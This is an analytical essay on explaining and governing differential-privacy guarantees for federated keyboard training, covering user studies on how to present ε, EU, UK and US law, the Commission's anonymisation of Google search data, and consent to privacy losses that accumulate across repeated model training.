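| Format | Odds of a better score, compared with sample reports | Odds of sharing, compared with the description without ε |
|---|---|---|
| Odds in words | 4.7 times | More than 2 times |
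| Odds with icons | 7.6 times | Nearly 2 times |
| Sample reports | – | Nearly 4 times |

The sample reports were the hardest to understand and the most persuasive. People who saw them also felt less well informed than those who had read about the survey without any protection. A company that chose the explanation that got the most users to agree to share would therefore pick the one they understood least.

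Both odds formats made people more likely to feel that they had enough information to decide. Compared with the description without ε, the formats did not make people feel that they understood the protection better or make them more confident in their decision.

Participants were less willing to share when the protection was weaker. Each increase of 1 in ε lowered the odds of sharing by about a fifth. This is the best evidence that people can use information about ε if someone first translates it into consequences.

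#### People who find numbers difficult

Nanayakkara and colleagues found that people with better number skills understood the risks better. According to Dibia and colleagues, a 2022 study by Franzen and colleagues had similarly found that numerical risk formats can improve understanding, but that people with weak number skills often struggle with them. Icons are meant to help these readers, and the format with icons had the best results overall.

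The two studies also use different baselines. Franzen and colleagues compared a person's risk from sharing data with the risk if nobody collected any data. Nanayakkara and colleagues compared it with the risk if collection went ahead without that person's data. The second comparison matches the definition of differential privacy. It also fits the choice a phone's owner has, since switching off federated learning on one phone doesn't stop Google from training the model on others.

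#### Seeing the effect on one's own text

*Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025) uses a slider instead of odds. Participants move it between five values of ε to see how the noise changes the wording of a text. The survey was designed for 720 people, with ten situations each. A slider works for a system that rewrites a message before sending it, but it would not suit a keyboard model, because the noise is added to the model's parameters and the user's messages look the same at any ε.

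### Whether numbers help people judge

The main argument for giving a number is that without one, as *Advancing Differential Privacy* notes, "differential privacy" can mean anything from perfect privacy to none. The employee survey shows that ordinary people notice differences in privacy protection when they see them as odds. In *Communicating Differential Privacy Guarantees to Data Subjects*, a talk based on both of these studies, Nanayakkara (2023) advised companies to give people the information that matters for their decision, even if it is complicated, and to make it understandable.

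One objection is that a number can reassure people whatever its value. In the employee survey, all three formats that included information about ε led to more sharing than the description that left it out. This alone doesn't prove that people were misled. At ε = 0.1 the risk was small, and some participants said the odds hardly changed, so they might as well give their opinion. The sample reports are more worrying because they increased sharing the most, even though people understood them less well than the other formats.

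Odds can also suggest more precision than they have. At ε = 0.5, participants read that 61 of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to believe they had answered no. A manager who starts at 50% can never become more than about 62% sure, but participants may think the manager would be convinced in those 61 cases. At ε = 4, the same wording doesn't show how sure the manager can become. If the participant answers no, there is a 50% chance that the noisy count is 1 or higher, and any such count makes the manager 98% sure.

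An explanation could avoid this by also stating how sure the manager could become. Kazan and colleagues recommend describing guarantees this way, but didn't test whether the public understands these descriptions better.

The odds also assume an attacker who knows everybody else's data and starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A typical keyboard user faces weaker attackers, so the figures may frighten people unnecessarily. The figures also assume that the software works correctly, and they may be too low if it contains an error of the kind auditors have found. An explanation can describe the assumed attacker in a sentence, but the reader cannot check the software for errors.

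Even people who work with data can misjudge how well a method protects privacy. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), researchers gave data users Wikipedia statistics protected by either differential privacy or rounding. Several participants thought rounding must be safer because it made the data less useful. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to privacy, because differential privacy can keep data more accurate than rounding does and still give a stronger guarantee.

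I think the evidence favours telling the public the odds, with icons, and leaving ε to the technical documentation. That evidence comes largely from one experiment with an imaginary employer, and it covers only a single release of data.

### Budgets that grow or renew

None of these experiments tested a budget that grows over time or renews. Nanayakkara and colleagues say that their scenario involves one query, and contrast it with the total ε of 19.61 that the US Census Bureau set for its redistricting data. Smart and colleagues treated protection as either present or absent. The slider in the 2025 study shows what noise does to one text, but not what an observer could learn from a hundred texts by the same person.

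For a keyboard, this is the most important gap. Written in the odds format, the guarantee for Google's English model would read roughly as follows, assuming that the phone takes part in every run and each has the same ρ of 0.215:

| Models covered | Results out of 100 that suggest the phone took part, if it didn't | If it did |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37 | 63 |
| Four | 26 | 74 |
| Forty, over ten years | 2 | 98 |

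A company could truthfully show users the first row every time it trained a model. Nobody has tested whether users would realise that the rows below it also apply to them. If people react to a larger ε as they did in the employee survey, fewer would be willing to take part after seeing the ten-year figures, so companies have a reason to show the shortest period.

The word "budget" may add to the confusion. When a privacy budget renews, the operator is allowed to reveal more about users, and what earlier models revealed stays revealed. A reader could easily take "your privacy budget resets every day" as good news, because a household has money to spend again when it starts a new monthly budget.

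Photographs might better explain how privacy loss adds up. One very grainy picture hides a face, but someone with forty copies, each with different grain, can combine them into a much clearer picture. To test this explanation, researchers could show people the odds for one model, for ten years or for both, with and without the photographs. They could then ask whether switching off federated learning today would undo what earlier models had revealed. It would not, and users who don't know that can't judge what a renewing budget means for them.

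## What the law requires today

A keyboard maker in Europe has to tell users why it uses their data and on what legal grounds, but not how large ε is. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its British counterpart and the US law against deceptive business practices neither require companies to publish ε nor set a maximum. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 mentions differential privacy in its preamble as one of several useful techniques, but gives no value. These are all general laws, and some national rule, law for a single sector or order against one company may impose a number.

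General privacy laws describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. Under the GDPR, data is anonymous if nobody has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person. Under US rules on health records, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is "very small". A company that uses ε = 4 has to make its own argument that this meets either standard.

### What operators have to tell users

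The GDPR covers information about identified or identifiable people, which includes much of what they type. Leaving the text on the phone does not by itself exempt an operator. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, cites a court ruling about a Facebook page whose owner received only statistics about visitors. The court held that a party that decides why and how to use personal data can be responsible for it, as a joint controller, even without having access to it.

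When a controller collects data from someone, it has to tell them:

- who it is and how to reach it;
- what it will use the data for, and on what legal basis;
- who will receive the data;
- how long it will keep the data, or how it decides this;
- what rights they have, such as access, erasure and objection.

The controller has to provide this information in concise, plain language. Nothing on the list concerns the strength of a technical protection, so a company can comply without mentioning the unit of privacy, the value of ε, or the period a budget covers.

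A company must not give users false reassurance. The EDPB says controllers should state clearly that they will process personal data to produce anonymous data, and should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. A company that promises its summaries "can't reveal" anyone's conversations therefore needs evidence that the risk of revealing them is negligible.

Controllers also have to document how they anonymised the data and how they tested the result. Before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, controllers have to assess its impact. These records could well include a value for ε, and a regulator can ask to see them, but the GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish them.

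### Consent, objection and withdrawal

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data. It has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person has to give it through a clear action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. A setting that is on by default, as federated learning is in Gboard, therefore can't rest on consent. The operator needs another basis, most plausibly its own legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against those of its users. Users can then object, and the operator has to tell them about this right clearly and separately from other information.

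A second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for reading information stored on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. In guidelines from 2024, the Board interpreted the rule to also cover results that software computes on the device and sends over the network. A model update from a phone seems to fit that description. An operator could dispute this interpretation, since the guidelines don't bind the courts, or argue that training is strictly necessary for the keyboard. The second argument looks weak to me because the keyboard still works when the owner switches training off.

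People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Apple asks about analytics while the owner sets up the device, and changing the answer later takes four taps, so it is debatable whether Apple meets this requirement.

Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful or undo the privacy loss from earlier models. If consent was the only legal basis, the operator has to erase the person's data. Erasing stored text is straightforward, but whether the duty extends to a model trained on that text depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

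### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so an operator has much to gain from showing that its model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The Board considers such a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about a person in the training set from the model, or obtain it through queries.

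The opinion lists evidence that regulators can consider. The list includes differential privacy as a technique developers might use in training, but the Board did not specify an ε. It also includes tests against known attacks, such as attempts to reconstruct training data or find out whether it included a particular person's data.

The opinion also gives operators a legal reason to use strong protection. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to delete the data or even the model. But if the company can show that the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the model's later use.

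#### The 2026 draft guidelines

The Board adopted its draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 to update an opinion from 2014. The consultation ran until 30 October, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes, and the final text may differ from the draft. The draft has three criteria:

1. *No Record Isolation.* The data contains no unique combination of values that relates to a single person.
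2. *No Linkage.* Nobody can match a record to information about the same person in another dataset.
3. *No Inference.* Nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about someone, meaning one that relies on data about that person, could affect their rights or interests, and could not come from knowledge about the population at large.

Data that meets all three is anonymous. If the data fails any of them, the company has to examine whether anyone could actually identify a person as a result. The company can either do the whole assessment separately for each party that might get the data or, more cautiously, ignore the differences between parties.

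A keyboard model has no records in the usual sense, so the third criterion matters most. To explain it, the EDPB imagines removing all of John Smith's data from a dataset and anonymising both versions. If both versions support a conclusion about him equally well, that conclusion comes from the population and not from his data. The definition of differential privacy makes the same comparison between D and D′, but the EDPB doesn't say how far apart the two results may be, which ε measures.

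digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* points out that the draft also doesn't tell companies when to use differential privacy. The 2014 opinion discussed the technique by name and warned that an operator has to keep track of the queries it answers, because their results can reveal more in combination. In the new draft, the Board similarly says that attackers often combine several sets of statistics from the same original data. An operator that assesses four keyboard models one at a time could therefore miss what they reveal together.

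The draft also affects the unit of privacy, because a record includes everything in the data known to relate to the same individual. The imaginary test therefore removes all of John Smith's data. A guarantee that covers one sentence doesn't meet that test, and a guarantee that covers one device meets it only for people who have a single device.

#### Would a given epsilon pass?

For every person in the data, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero. An attack that succeeds against only one person still counts if the attacker can be confident enough of the result to treat that person differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attack doesn't count because the attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of the inferred salaries is correct.

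At ε = 0.1, leaving δ aside, an observer who starts out 50% sure that a person's data was used can't become more than 52.5% sure. It would be hard to call that identification. At ε = 4.7, the figure for Google's English keyboard model, the observer could in principle become 99% sure, so Google would need further arguments. It could point out that the best attacker is right only 63% of the time on average, or argue that no real attacker knows everyone else's data.

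The Board allows arguments of the second kind, because it considers only the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. But it cautions companies against assuming that attackers lack motivation, and its list of possible attackers includes rogue employees, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. It also recommends reassessing the risk as technology improves. Differential privacy has an advantage because its limit on privacy loss also holds against future attacks, as long as the operator releases nothing more from the same data.

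### The SRB ruling

The draft guidelines incorporate a September 2025 judgment by the EU's highest court in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, but had not listed Deloitte as a recipient in its privacy notice.

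The SRB argued that the comments were anonymous from Deloitte's position, so it had not shared any personal data. The court accepted that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But it held that the duty to inform people arises when the controller collects their data, and therefore has to be judged from the controller's position at that time. The SRB knew who had written the comments, so it had to tell those people who would receive the comments.

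A federated learning operator therefore can't leave a recipient out of its privacy notice on the grounds that noise will make the data anonymous for that recipient. If the data is personal for the operator when it is collected, the operator has to name the recipient, or at least the kind of recipient. The judgment doesn't require anyone to describe the noise.

#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient has such means. The Commission could also set criteria for when data with names replaced by codes stops being personal for certain organisations. Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon note in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of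 Heuristics* that the package would also shift the balance of power between the European Data Protection Board and the Commission. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the new definition in a joint opinion in early 2026.

The standard was still "in motion" in July 2026, according to *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), a paper from the information policy think tank CIPL. If the proposal became law, an operator that received only noisy sums might have fewer duties than it has now. The proposal sets no limit on ε.

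### How the Commission anonymised Google's search data

In a recent decision under the Digital Markets Act, a European authority had to specify anonymisation in detail. The Act requires Google to share data about searches, results and clicks with rival search engines, and to anonymise any personal data in it. Google's first offer included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* reports that this removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and that only one company took out a licence.

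On 16 July 2026, the Commission prescribed a different method:

1. Google removes user identifiers and exact times, so that rivals can't easily connect one person's searches.
2. It drops a query if any name, address, number or single word in it has appeared in the searches of no more than 50 signed-in users over 13 months. It also drops queries longer than 95% of those in the same language.
3. It replaces the user's location with a large region. At least 1,000 signed-in users have to share the same region, language and type of device that day. If fewer do, Google gives only the country, and if that is still not enough, it removes the query.
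4. It may link up to three successive queries if the user was refining the same search.

Contracts and audits address the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment and delete it after 13 months, and they must not try to identify anyone. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an independent auditor checks each recipient before it gets any data, again within six months, and then every year.

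#### Why the Commission did not use differential privacy

Desfontaines explains the choice in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. The Commission paid him to help design the method, so he is well informed but not neutral. He writes that a formal guarantee against any attacker would be largely incompatible with keeping the data useful. Rivals can already answer common queries but need data on rare ones, and 15% of the queries Google sees each day are new.

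The definition of differential privacy shows why this is a problem. Suppose Alice is the only person who typed a certain query, and S is the set of results that contain it. Without her data, the query can't appear, unless the program invents queries. Therefore

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ.

If δ is one in a million, the query has at most that chance of appearing, however large ε is. At ε = 1, about 14 people have to type a query before it can have a better than even chance of appearing, and at ε = 10, three people do. These figures assume the guarantee covers one query per person. Protecting a year of each person's searches would require more people for each query. Over 13 months, 80% to 90% of distinct queries are each typed by only one user, so differential privacy would rule out releasing most of them.

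This reason doesn't apply to a keyboard model, because each training step combines updates from thousands of phones, whereas the search dataset contains the exact words individuals typed. The Commission's choice is therefore not evidence that differential privacy is impractical for federated learning.

#### The standard the Commission used instead

The Commission accepted that the technical steps would leave some risk. It considered this risk too high if an attacker could do any of the following:

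- choose a person and, with significant probability, find some of their searches with high certainty;
- choose a random search and, with significant probability, identify its author with high certainty;
- identify a large number of users with high certainty by reasonably simple methods.

The contracts are then supposed to reduce any remaining risk to an insignificant level. The test gives no figures for "significant probability" or "high certainty".

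#### Objections

Google publicly attacked an earlier draft of the measures, from April. According to The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU*, Google scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii warned that a team at the company had broken the scheme in two hours. The Commission replied that the whole exercise had lasted at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers, and that the examples were carefully chosen worst cases. Desfontaines adds that Google had mostly not checked whether its identifications were correct. The Commission still tightened the measures afterwards, raising the minimum group size in step 3 from 50 to 1,000, enlarging the regions and removing links to advertisers' pages.

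Google and the Commission may both be right, because they asked different questions. Google looked for anyone who could be identified, while the Commission asked how often an attack would succeed on typical records. Like Google's approach, differential privacy considers the worst case, and the Board's draft guidelines require the risk to be insignificant for every individual. If a few users remain identifiable after the technical steps, the dataset is anonymous only if the law also takes the contracts into account.

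Whether contracts can count towards making data anonymous is disputed. Google argued that the data has to be anonymous before it leaves Google's servers. The Commission relied on draft guidelines it had written with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), under which contracts can reduce the risk that remains after technical measures. The EDPB's own draft on anonymisation likewise accepts contracts only as a complement to technical measures, and points out that the parties may change or ignore them. ICLE's *The European Commission’s Search-Data Trust Fall*, an analysis of the April draft, calls both the technical measures and the contracts inadequate. It argues that if the data's anonymity depends on audits that can't be trusted, sharing the data was never lawful.

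Lison and colleagues object to the technical steps, which they call rules of thumb. The steps check the words, length and location separately, but not how many people submitted the whole combination, so they can miss a unique query made up entirely of common words. Lison and colleagues would prefer full k-anonymity, in which at least k people share every released combination, and would alter rare queries instead of deleting them. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik also considered the April filters inadequate for daily records on this scale.

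The final decision doesn't resolve the point about combinations. Its larger groups apply only to location, language and device, and the filter for rare words removes just 10% to 20% of unique queries. The Commission's best reply is that a unique query identifies its author only if it contains identifying information or an attacker can connect it to the author's other searches. Its experts tested this by having a language model group queries that might come from the same person. They reviewed the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups. Many were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. Five is a small sample for that conclusion, though the experts also measured how often the grouping succeeded.

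The Commission also had a reason not to alter the queries. Google had proposed replacing each rare query with a similar, more common one. In one example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow". A computer rated the two as 97% similar, but the second no longer mentions a bus.

Google challenged the decision in court in September 2026. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend the order. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google argues, among other things, that the order lacks adequate safeguards, user knowledge and consent. The case could settle whether contracts can help make data anonymous. The answer would also matter to an operator with a weak ε and strict access rules.

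### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules on information, consent and withdrawal after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on privacy technologies in 2023 that covers both federated learning and differential privacy. The ICO warns that model updates can leak personal data, and recommends combining federated learning with other protections. It accepts that differential privacy can make results anonymous if an operator adds enough noise, but it sets no maximum for ε.

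In separate guidance on anonymisation, completed in 2025, the ICO asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone, meaning a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge of the data who can use the internet and public records and make enquiries. This intruder is far weaker than the attacker in the definition of differential privacy. A model with a large ε could therefore pass the ICO's test, particularly if attacks on it had failed. The company would still have to consider people who know more, such as its own staff.

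### The United States

#### Voluntary guidelines from NIST

The US has official guidelines on differential privacy, but companies don't have to follow them. A 2023 executive order asked for the guidelines so that federal agencies could judge how well the technique protects people. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and NIST published the final guidelines, SP 800-226, in March 2025.

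NIST arranges the parts of a privacy guarantee in a pyramid. Epsilon and the unit of privacy are at the top, the correctness of the algorithm and the accuracy of the results are below them, and security and the question of whom people have to trust are at the base. The upper parts protect people only if the lower ones hold. For example, a small epsilon is of little use if an intruder can copy the original data.

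NIST's guidelines don't prescribe a value for ε. NIST treats the unit of privacy as equally important and explains how a privacy budget limits the total loss from successive releases. An agency could use the guidelines to question a supplier, or bind the supplier to them by contract. The guidelines don't require a phone company to tell its users the total privacy loss.

#### Deceptive privacy claims

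US companies face more legal risk from their privacy claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to those decisions.

In 2024, the FTC took action against Avast, a maker of antivirus software. Avast had told users that it would share their data only in anonymous and aggregate form, but the FTC alleged that it sold detailed browsing records that buyers could link to individuals. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million. In an earlier case, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete models it had trained on users' pictures. Both cases show that the FTC can examine whether a privacy promise is true, although neither involved an ε.

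The same power could cover a false claim about ε. Suppose a company advertised ε = 1, but its software provided ε = 2 because of an accounting error like the one Cebere and colleagues found. An audit or a review of the code could prove the claim false. The company might reply that ordinary users don't know what ε means and that the difference did not affect their choices.

Claims without numbers are harder to assess, because a company with a very large ε could truthfully call its system differentially private. Whether this misleads people depends on what they think the term means. Cummings and colleagues found that short descriptions of differential privacy made readers more confident that hackers could not get their data, even though some systems don't prevent this. The FTC could use such evidence. If a company says nothing about differential privacy, the FTC has no claim to test against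 ε.

#### The ban on noise in official statistics

The US Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) rules out differential privacy in all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The order, which took effect on 4 June, bans "noise infusion", which it defines as modifying data by adding random values. The agencies must instead make figures less detailed, for instance by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

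The order does not apply to companies. It also exempts data that the two agencies share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics under certain laws, and commissioned products that use no legally protected data. NIST belongs to the same department, but the order does not cover it.

Rounding can't replace the protection that noise gives. In the earlier example, an employer sees a count of staff in cancer treatment. If the true count is 14, rounding to the nearest ten gives 10. If a new employee raises the count to 15, the published figure becomes 20, and an employer who knew that the count had been 14 learns that the new employee is in treatment. Rounding usually hides a change of one, but it can also reveal one with certainty, so no finite ε holds with δ = 0.

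The order names accurate and objective information as the department's primary aim but doesn't explain why noise is incompatible with it. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) reports that Census officials have since said publicly that noise erodes trust in statistics because advanced techniques are hard to explain. They also described the balance between accuracy, confidentiality and detail as a policy choice, and said the department had put accuracy first.

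Desfontaines replies in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that banning noise removes the best tool for managing the trade-off between privacy and accuracy but leaves the trade-off in place. The Census Bureau had relied mainly on swapping details between records until it found that attackers could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. It then chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because this kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack. The 2020 figures were still less accurate than those for 2010, and the errors were more visible, which angered many users of the data.

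The law still requires the agencies to protect confidentiality, so they may have to publish much less detail to compensate. PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), issued jointly by five data and population organisations, predicts less privacy, less usable data or both. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) also criticises the procedure, because the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical judgment.

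Some effects appeared within weeks. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) reports an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, a major source of local statistics. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Census leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any data products, though they did not rule out publishing some in less detail.

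## How much users should be told, and what they consent to

Neither the GDPR nor US consumer law makes a keyboard maker publish its total privacy loss. The case for telling users anyway has four premises:

1. People who contribute data should learn of risks that could change their decision.
2. The privacy loss that builds up over successive models is such a risk.
3. A company can explain it in a way that people understand.
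4. Telling users achieves something that telling experts does not.

### Is consent the right test?

Informed consent comes from medicine, where doctors have to explain a treatment's risks before they ask for a signature. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that data companies have borrowed the consent form but not the ethics review that comes before it. Before a patient is asked to join a risky trial, an ethics board has already decided that the risks are worth taking. Online, consent is usually the only safeguard. Once users agree, or fail to object, almost any practice becomes permissible and the company no longer has to defend it. A more detailed notice could therefore help the company more than its users.

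They also point out that refusing may change little. The US retailer Target studied customers on its baby-shower registry to work out what pregnant women tend to buy, then used the pattern to find other customers who were probably pregnant but had not told Target.

Differential privacy separates these two problems. As in the smoking example, Alice's refusal can't stop anyone from drawing conclusions about her from what people generally do. The privacy budget covers only the effect of her own participation, so a notice about it describes the part of the risk that her decision controls. The point about ethics boards still holds, but it is a reason to have somebody else review the system as well, not to tell Alice less.

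Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, gives individual choice a smaller role. It defines privacy as information flow appropriate to its social setting. According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), a privacy norm specifies whose information it is, who sends and receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it may flow. For example, a family doctor may send a patient's record to a specialist when the patient asks for a referral.

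*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) adds the technical properties of the flow, including the value of ε, to this list. Typed text that reaches a company under a total ε of 4.7 is then a different flow from the same text under a total ε of 36.7, and society could accept one and reject the other. Benthall and Cummings admit that expectations about differential privacy have not settled, partly because many people don't know how it works.

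*PIMENTO* (2026), a system for querying text, can use such expectations when calculating how much noise to add. It translates norms from ordinary language into database rules, and can then exclude information the recipient is already allowed to see from the calculation. But someone has to write the norms first, and people can hardly develop a norm about totals that companies don't publish, so contextual integrity also gives a reason for disclosure.

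### A bound is not a forecast

Critics of the second premise can say that ε does not measure anyone's actual risk. *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that ε bounds the risk for all individuals across all possible datasets, so it is hard to tell what a given value means for the people in a particular dataset. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) even questions whether any value other than zero has a clear interpretation. If so, a company that tells Alice her total has reached 36.7 may frighten her about attacks that nobody could carry out.

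Dwork and colleagues imagine a world of humans and ghosts who live, work and fall ill in the same way, except that ghosts have no records in any database. An observer has 50 years to find out whether a particular 50-year-old is a human or a ghost. The observer may know everything about that person's life and even run clinical trials on them. The observer still can't tell if the total privacy loss over all those databases and years is small, but might or might not succeed if it is large.

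With a total of 36.7, the company's mathematical promise no longer protects Alice, and she depends on attackers being weak or uninterested. This doesn't mean she is in danger, but a reasonable person might still want to know it before agreeing. In the employee survey by Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, people became less willing to share as ε rose, so such information can change decisions. The company also has to say that the figure describes a worst case.

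### Explaining a total

Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a "transparency paradox" that could undermine the third premise. If a privacy notice is simple enough to read, it leaves out details that matter, but adding them would confuse even sophisticated users.

Privacy budgets have confused even people with far more reason to understand them than phone owners have. In *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018), a test of a tool that helps researchers release statistics, 11 of 20 participants said they found the concept confusing. People at three of the seven organisations that Dwork and colleagues studied reported trouble explaining it to their coworkers. One said that non-technical staff struggled to accept that a budget had run out and that they could ask no more questions.

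Two findings partly answer this objection. Participants in the usability test could still work with the tool, so people may be able to act sensibly without fully understanding the concept. Dwork and colleagues also found that simulations persuaded colleagues when theorems had not. But those simulations showed that noisy results stay accurate, which is easier to see than how privacy loss accumulates.

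Bruns and Winkler (2024) offer a more modest standard in *Dynamic consent*, an article on medical research. They write that consent can never be fully informed, but that it should be relevantly informed. For a keyboard, the relevant facts might be that the privacy loss adds up, how large it can get, and that leaving doesn't reverse it. The odds format can convey the loss from a single release, but nobody has shown that it works for a growing total, so the third premise is the weakest of the four.

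### What users know that experts don't

Experts can do much more with a privacy budget than most users. They can notice that it resets every month, compare it with a competitor's and complain to a regulator. Dwork and colleagues designed their Epsilon Registry for experts. One could conclude that a company should inform experts and not users.

But Alice knows things that an expert reading Google's figures doesn't, such as that she types on three devices and is writing to a lawyer about a violent husband. Only she can switch off training on her phones. Users like her may be a small minority, but the fourth premise requires only that some users would decide differently. Many experts also want users to have the information. Seven of the 12 whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed would put a privacy label inside the app or service.

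### What one "yes" covers

Suppose a firm trains a new keyboard model every month and always uses the same budget per run, the ρ of 0.215 that Google states for its English model. A phone that takes part every time has these totals:

| Monthly runs | ρ | ε at δ = 10^(−10) | Best attacker's success from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 4.7 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 9.8 | 74% |
| 12 | 2.58 | 18.0 | 87% |
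| 24 | 5.16 | 27.0 | 95% |
| 60 | 12.9 | 47.4 | 99.4% |

If Alice agreed once, five years ago, did she agree to the last row?

Medical researchers have argued about a similar question for years, because biobanks store tissue and health data for studies that nobody has planned yet. Most biobanks can't ask donors about every study, so many use *broad consent*, in which a donor agrees once to certain kinds of research and can withdraw at any time. Some researchers propose *dynamic consent*, in which donors receive a request for each new study through an app or website.

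Bruns and Winkler defend broad consent because some donors want to support research in general, and forcing them to decide about every study would not respect their autonomy. In a German survey they cite, most cancer patients preferred broad consent, and consent to each study was the least popular option. If donors want to know how researchers use their data, a biobank can tell them about every study without asking permission each time, and anyone who objects can leave. The biobank has to ask again only if a new use falls outside the original consent.

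Patients who support broad consent still have reservations about it. Van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, interviewed 22 members and representatives of German patient organisations. Most approved of sharing data for research, but they criticised broad consent for giving them too little information and for lasting too long, which in Europe can be up to 30 years.

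Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research*, argue that an old consent loses its force as the methods, purposes, types of data and oversight change. None of these has to change when a keyboard model is trained repeatedly. The sixtieth run can have the same purpose, data and noise as the first, so each run looks like something Alice agreed to, even though the total privacy loss has grown.

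Alice's consent to a kind of use therefore isn't enough. Unless the firm told her how large the total could become, the fairest reading is that she agreed to let it use her data to improve suggestions at about the level of risk it described. If it described one run, she has not agreed to 60. Bruns and Winkler's own rule would then require the firm to ask again. The firm could avoid this by stating a maximum total in its original request. The same reasoning applies to Gboard, where Google doesn't ask because training is on by default. An owner who leaves it on has accepted no more than Google's description covers.

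### Why leaving is only half a remedy

If Alice leaves the monthly firm after a year, her total privacy loss stays at ρ = 2.58, or ε = 18.0. If she had stayed for five years, ε would have reached 47.4. Leaving doesn't reduce the total, because anyone who saved the 12 models she contributed to can still study them. Her data may also keep influencing the keyboard if later training runs start from one of those models.

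Researchers have developed methods for removing a person's influence from a model. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey of this work, defines the goal as a model that performs as closely as possible to one retrained without that person's data. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch. Another, FedEraser, reconstructs the model from the updates that each participant sent during training. The server therefore has to keep each participant's updates, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide from it.

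Neither method affects the copies of the old model that other people already have. Retraining also increases the privacy loss of the users who stay, because the new run uses their data again. One such request could double their ρ for that model to 0.43 and raise their ε from 4.7 to 6.7. After ten requests, each with its own retraining, their ε would be 17.1. Alice's bound would not improve, because the original model is still in circulation. For a model with differential privacy, it makes more sense to leave her out of the next scheduled run and tell her plainly what this can't undo.

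### Caps, renewed consent and expiry dates

Nobody can reverse the loss, so any limit has to take effect before the loss occurs. With a fixed cap of ρ = 0.86, the monthly firm would have to stop using Alice's phone after four months. To stay under the cap for five years of monthly runs, it would need almost four times as much noise in each run. The cap protects Alice even if she never reads a notice, and a company can't persuade her to waive it, but it also stops people who would happily contribute more.

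The firm could ask Alice again whenever she reaches the cap. This lets willing people continue, but she would face the question three times a year. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns that repeated requests cause fatigue and that consent loses what makes it valid once it becomes routine. And if the firm asks only about the next 0.86, Alice could say yes three times without learning that her total would reach 3.44, or an ε of 21.2.

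With automatic expiry, participation ends on a set date unless the person renews it. In *Click Here to Consent Forever*, Custers (2016) suggests expiry dates because websites rarely ask again after registration, so agreeing once often means agreeing forever. Custers presents the idea as a starting point for discussion and says it may be useful in some situations. For a keyboard, the main advantage is that people who have forgotten about the setting stop participating.

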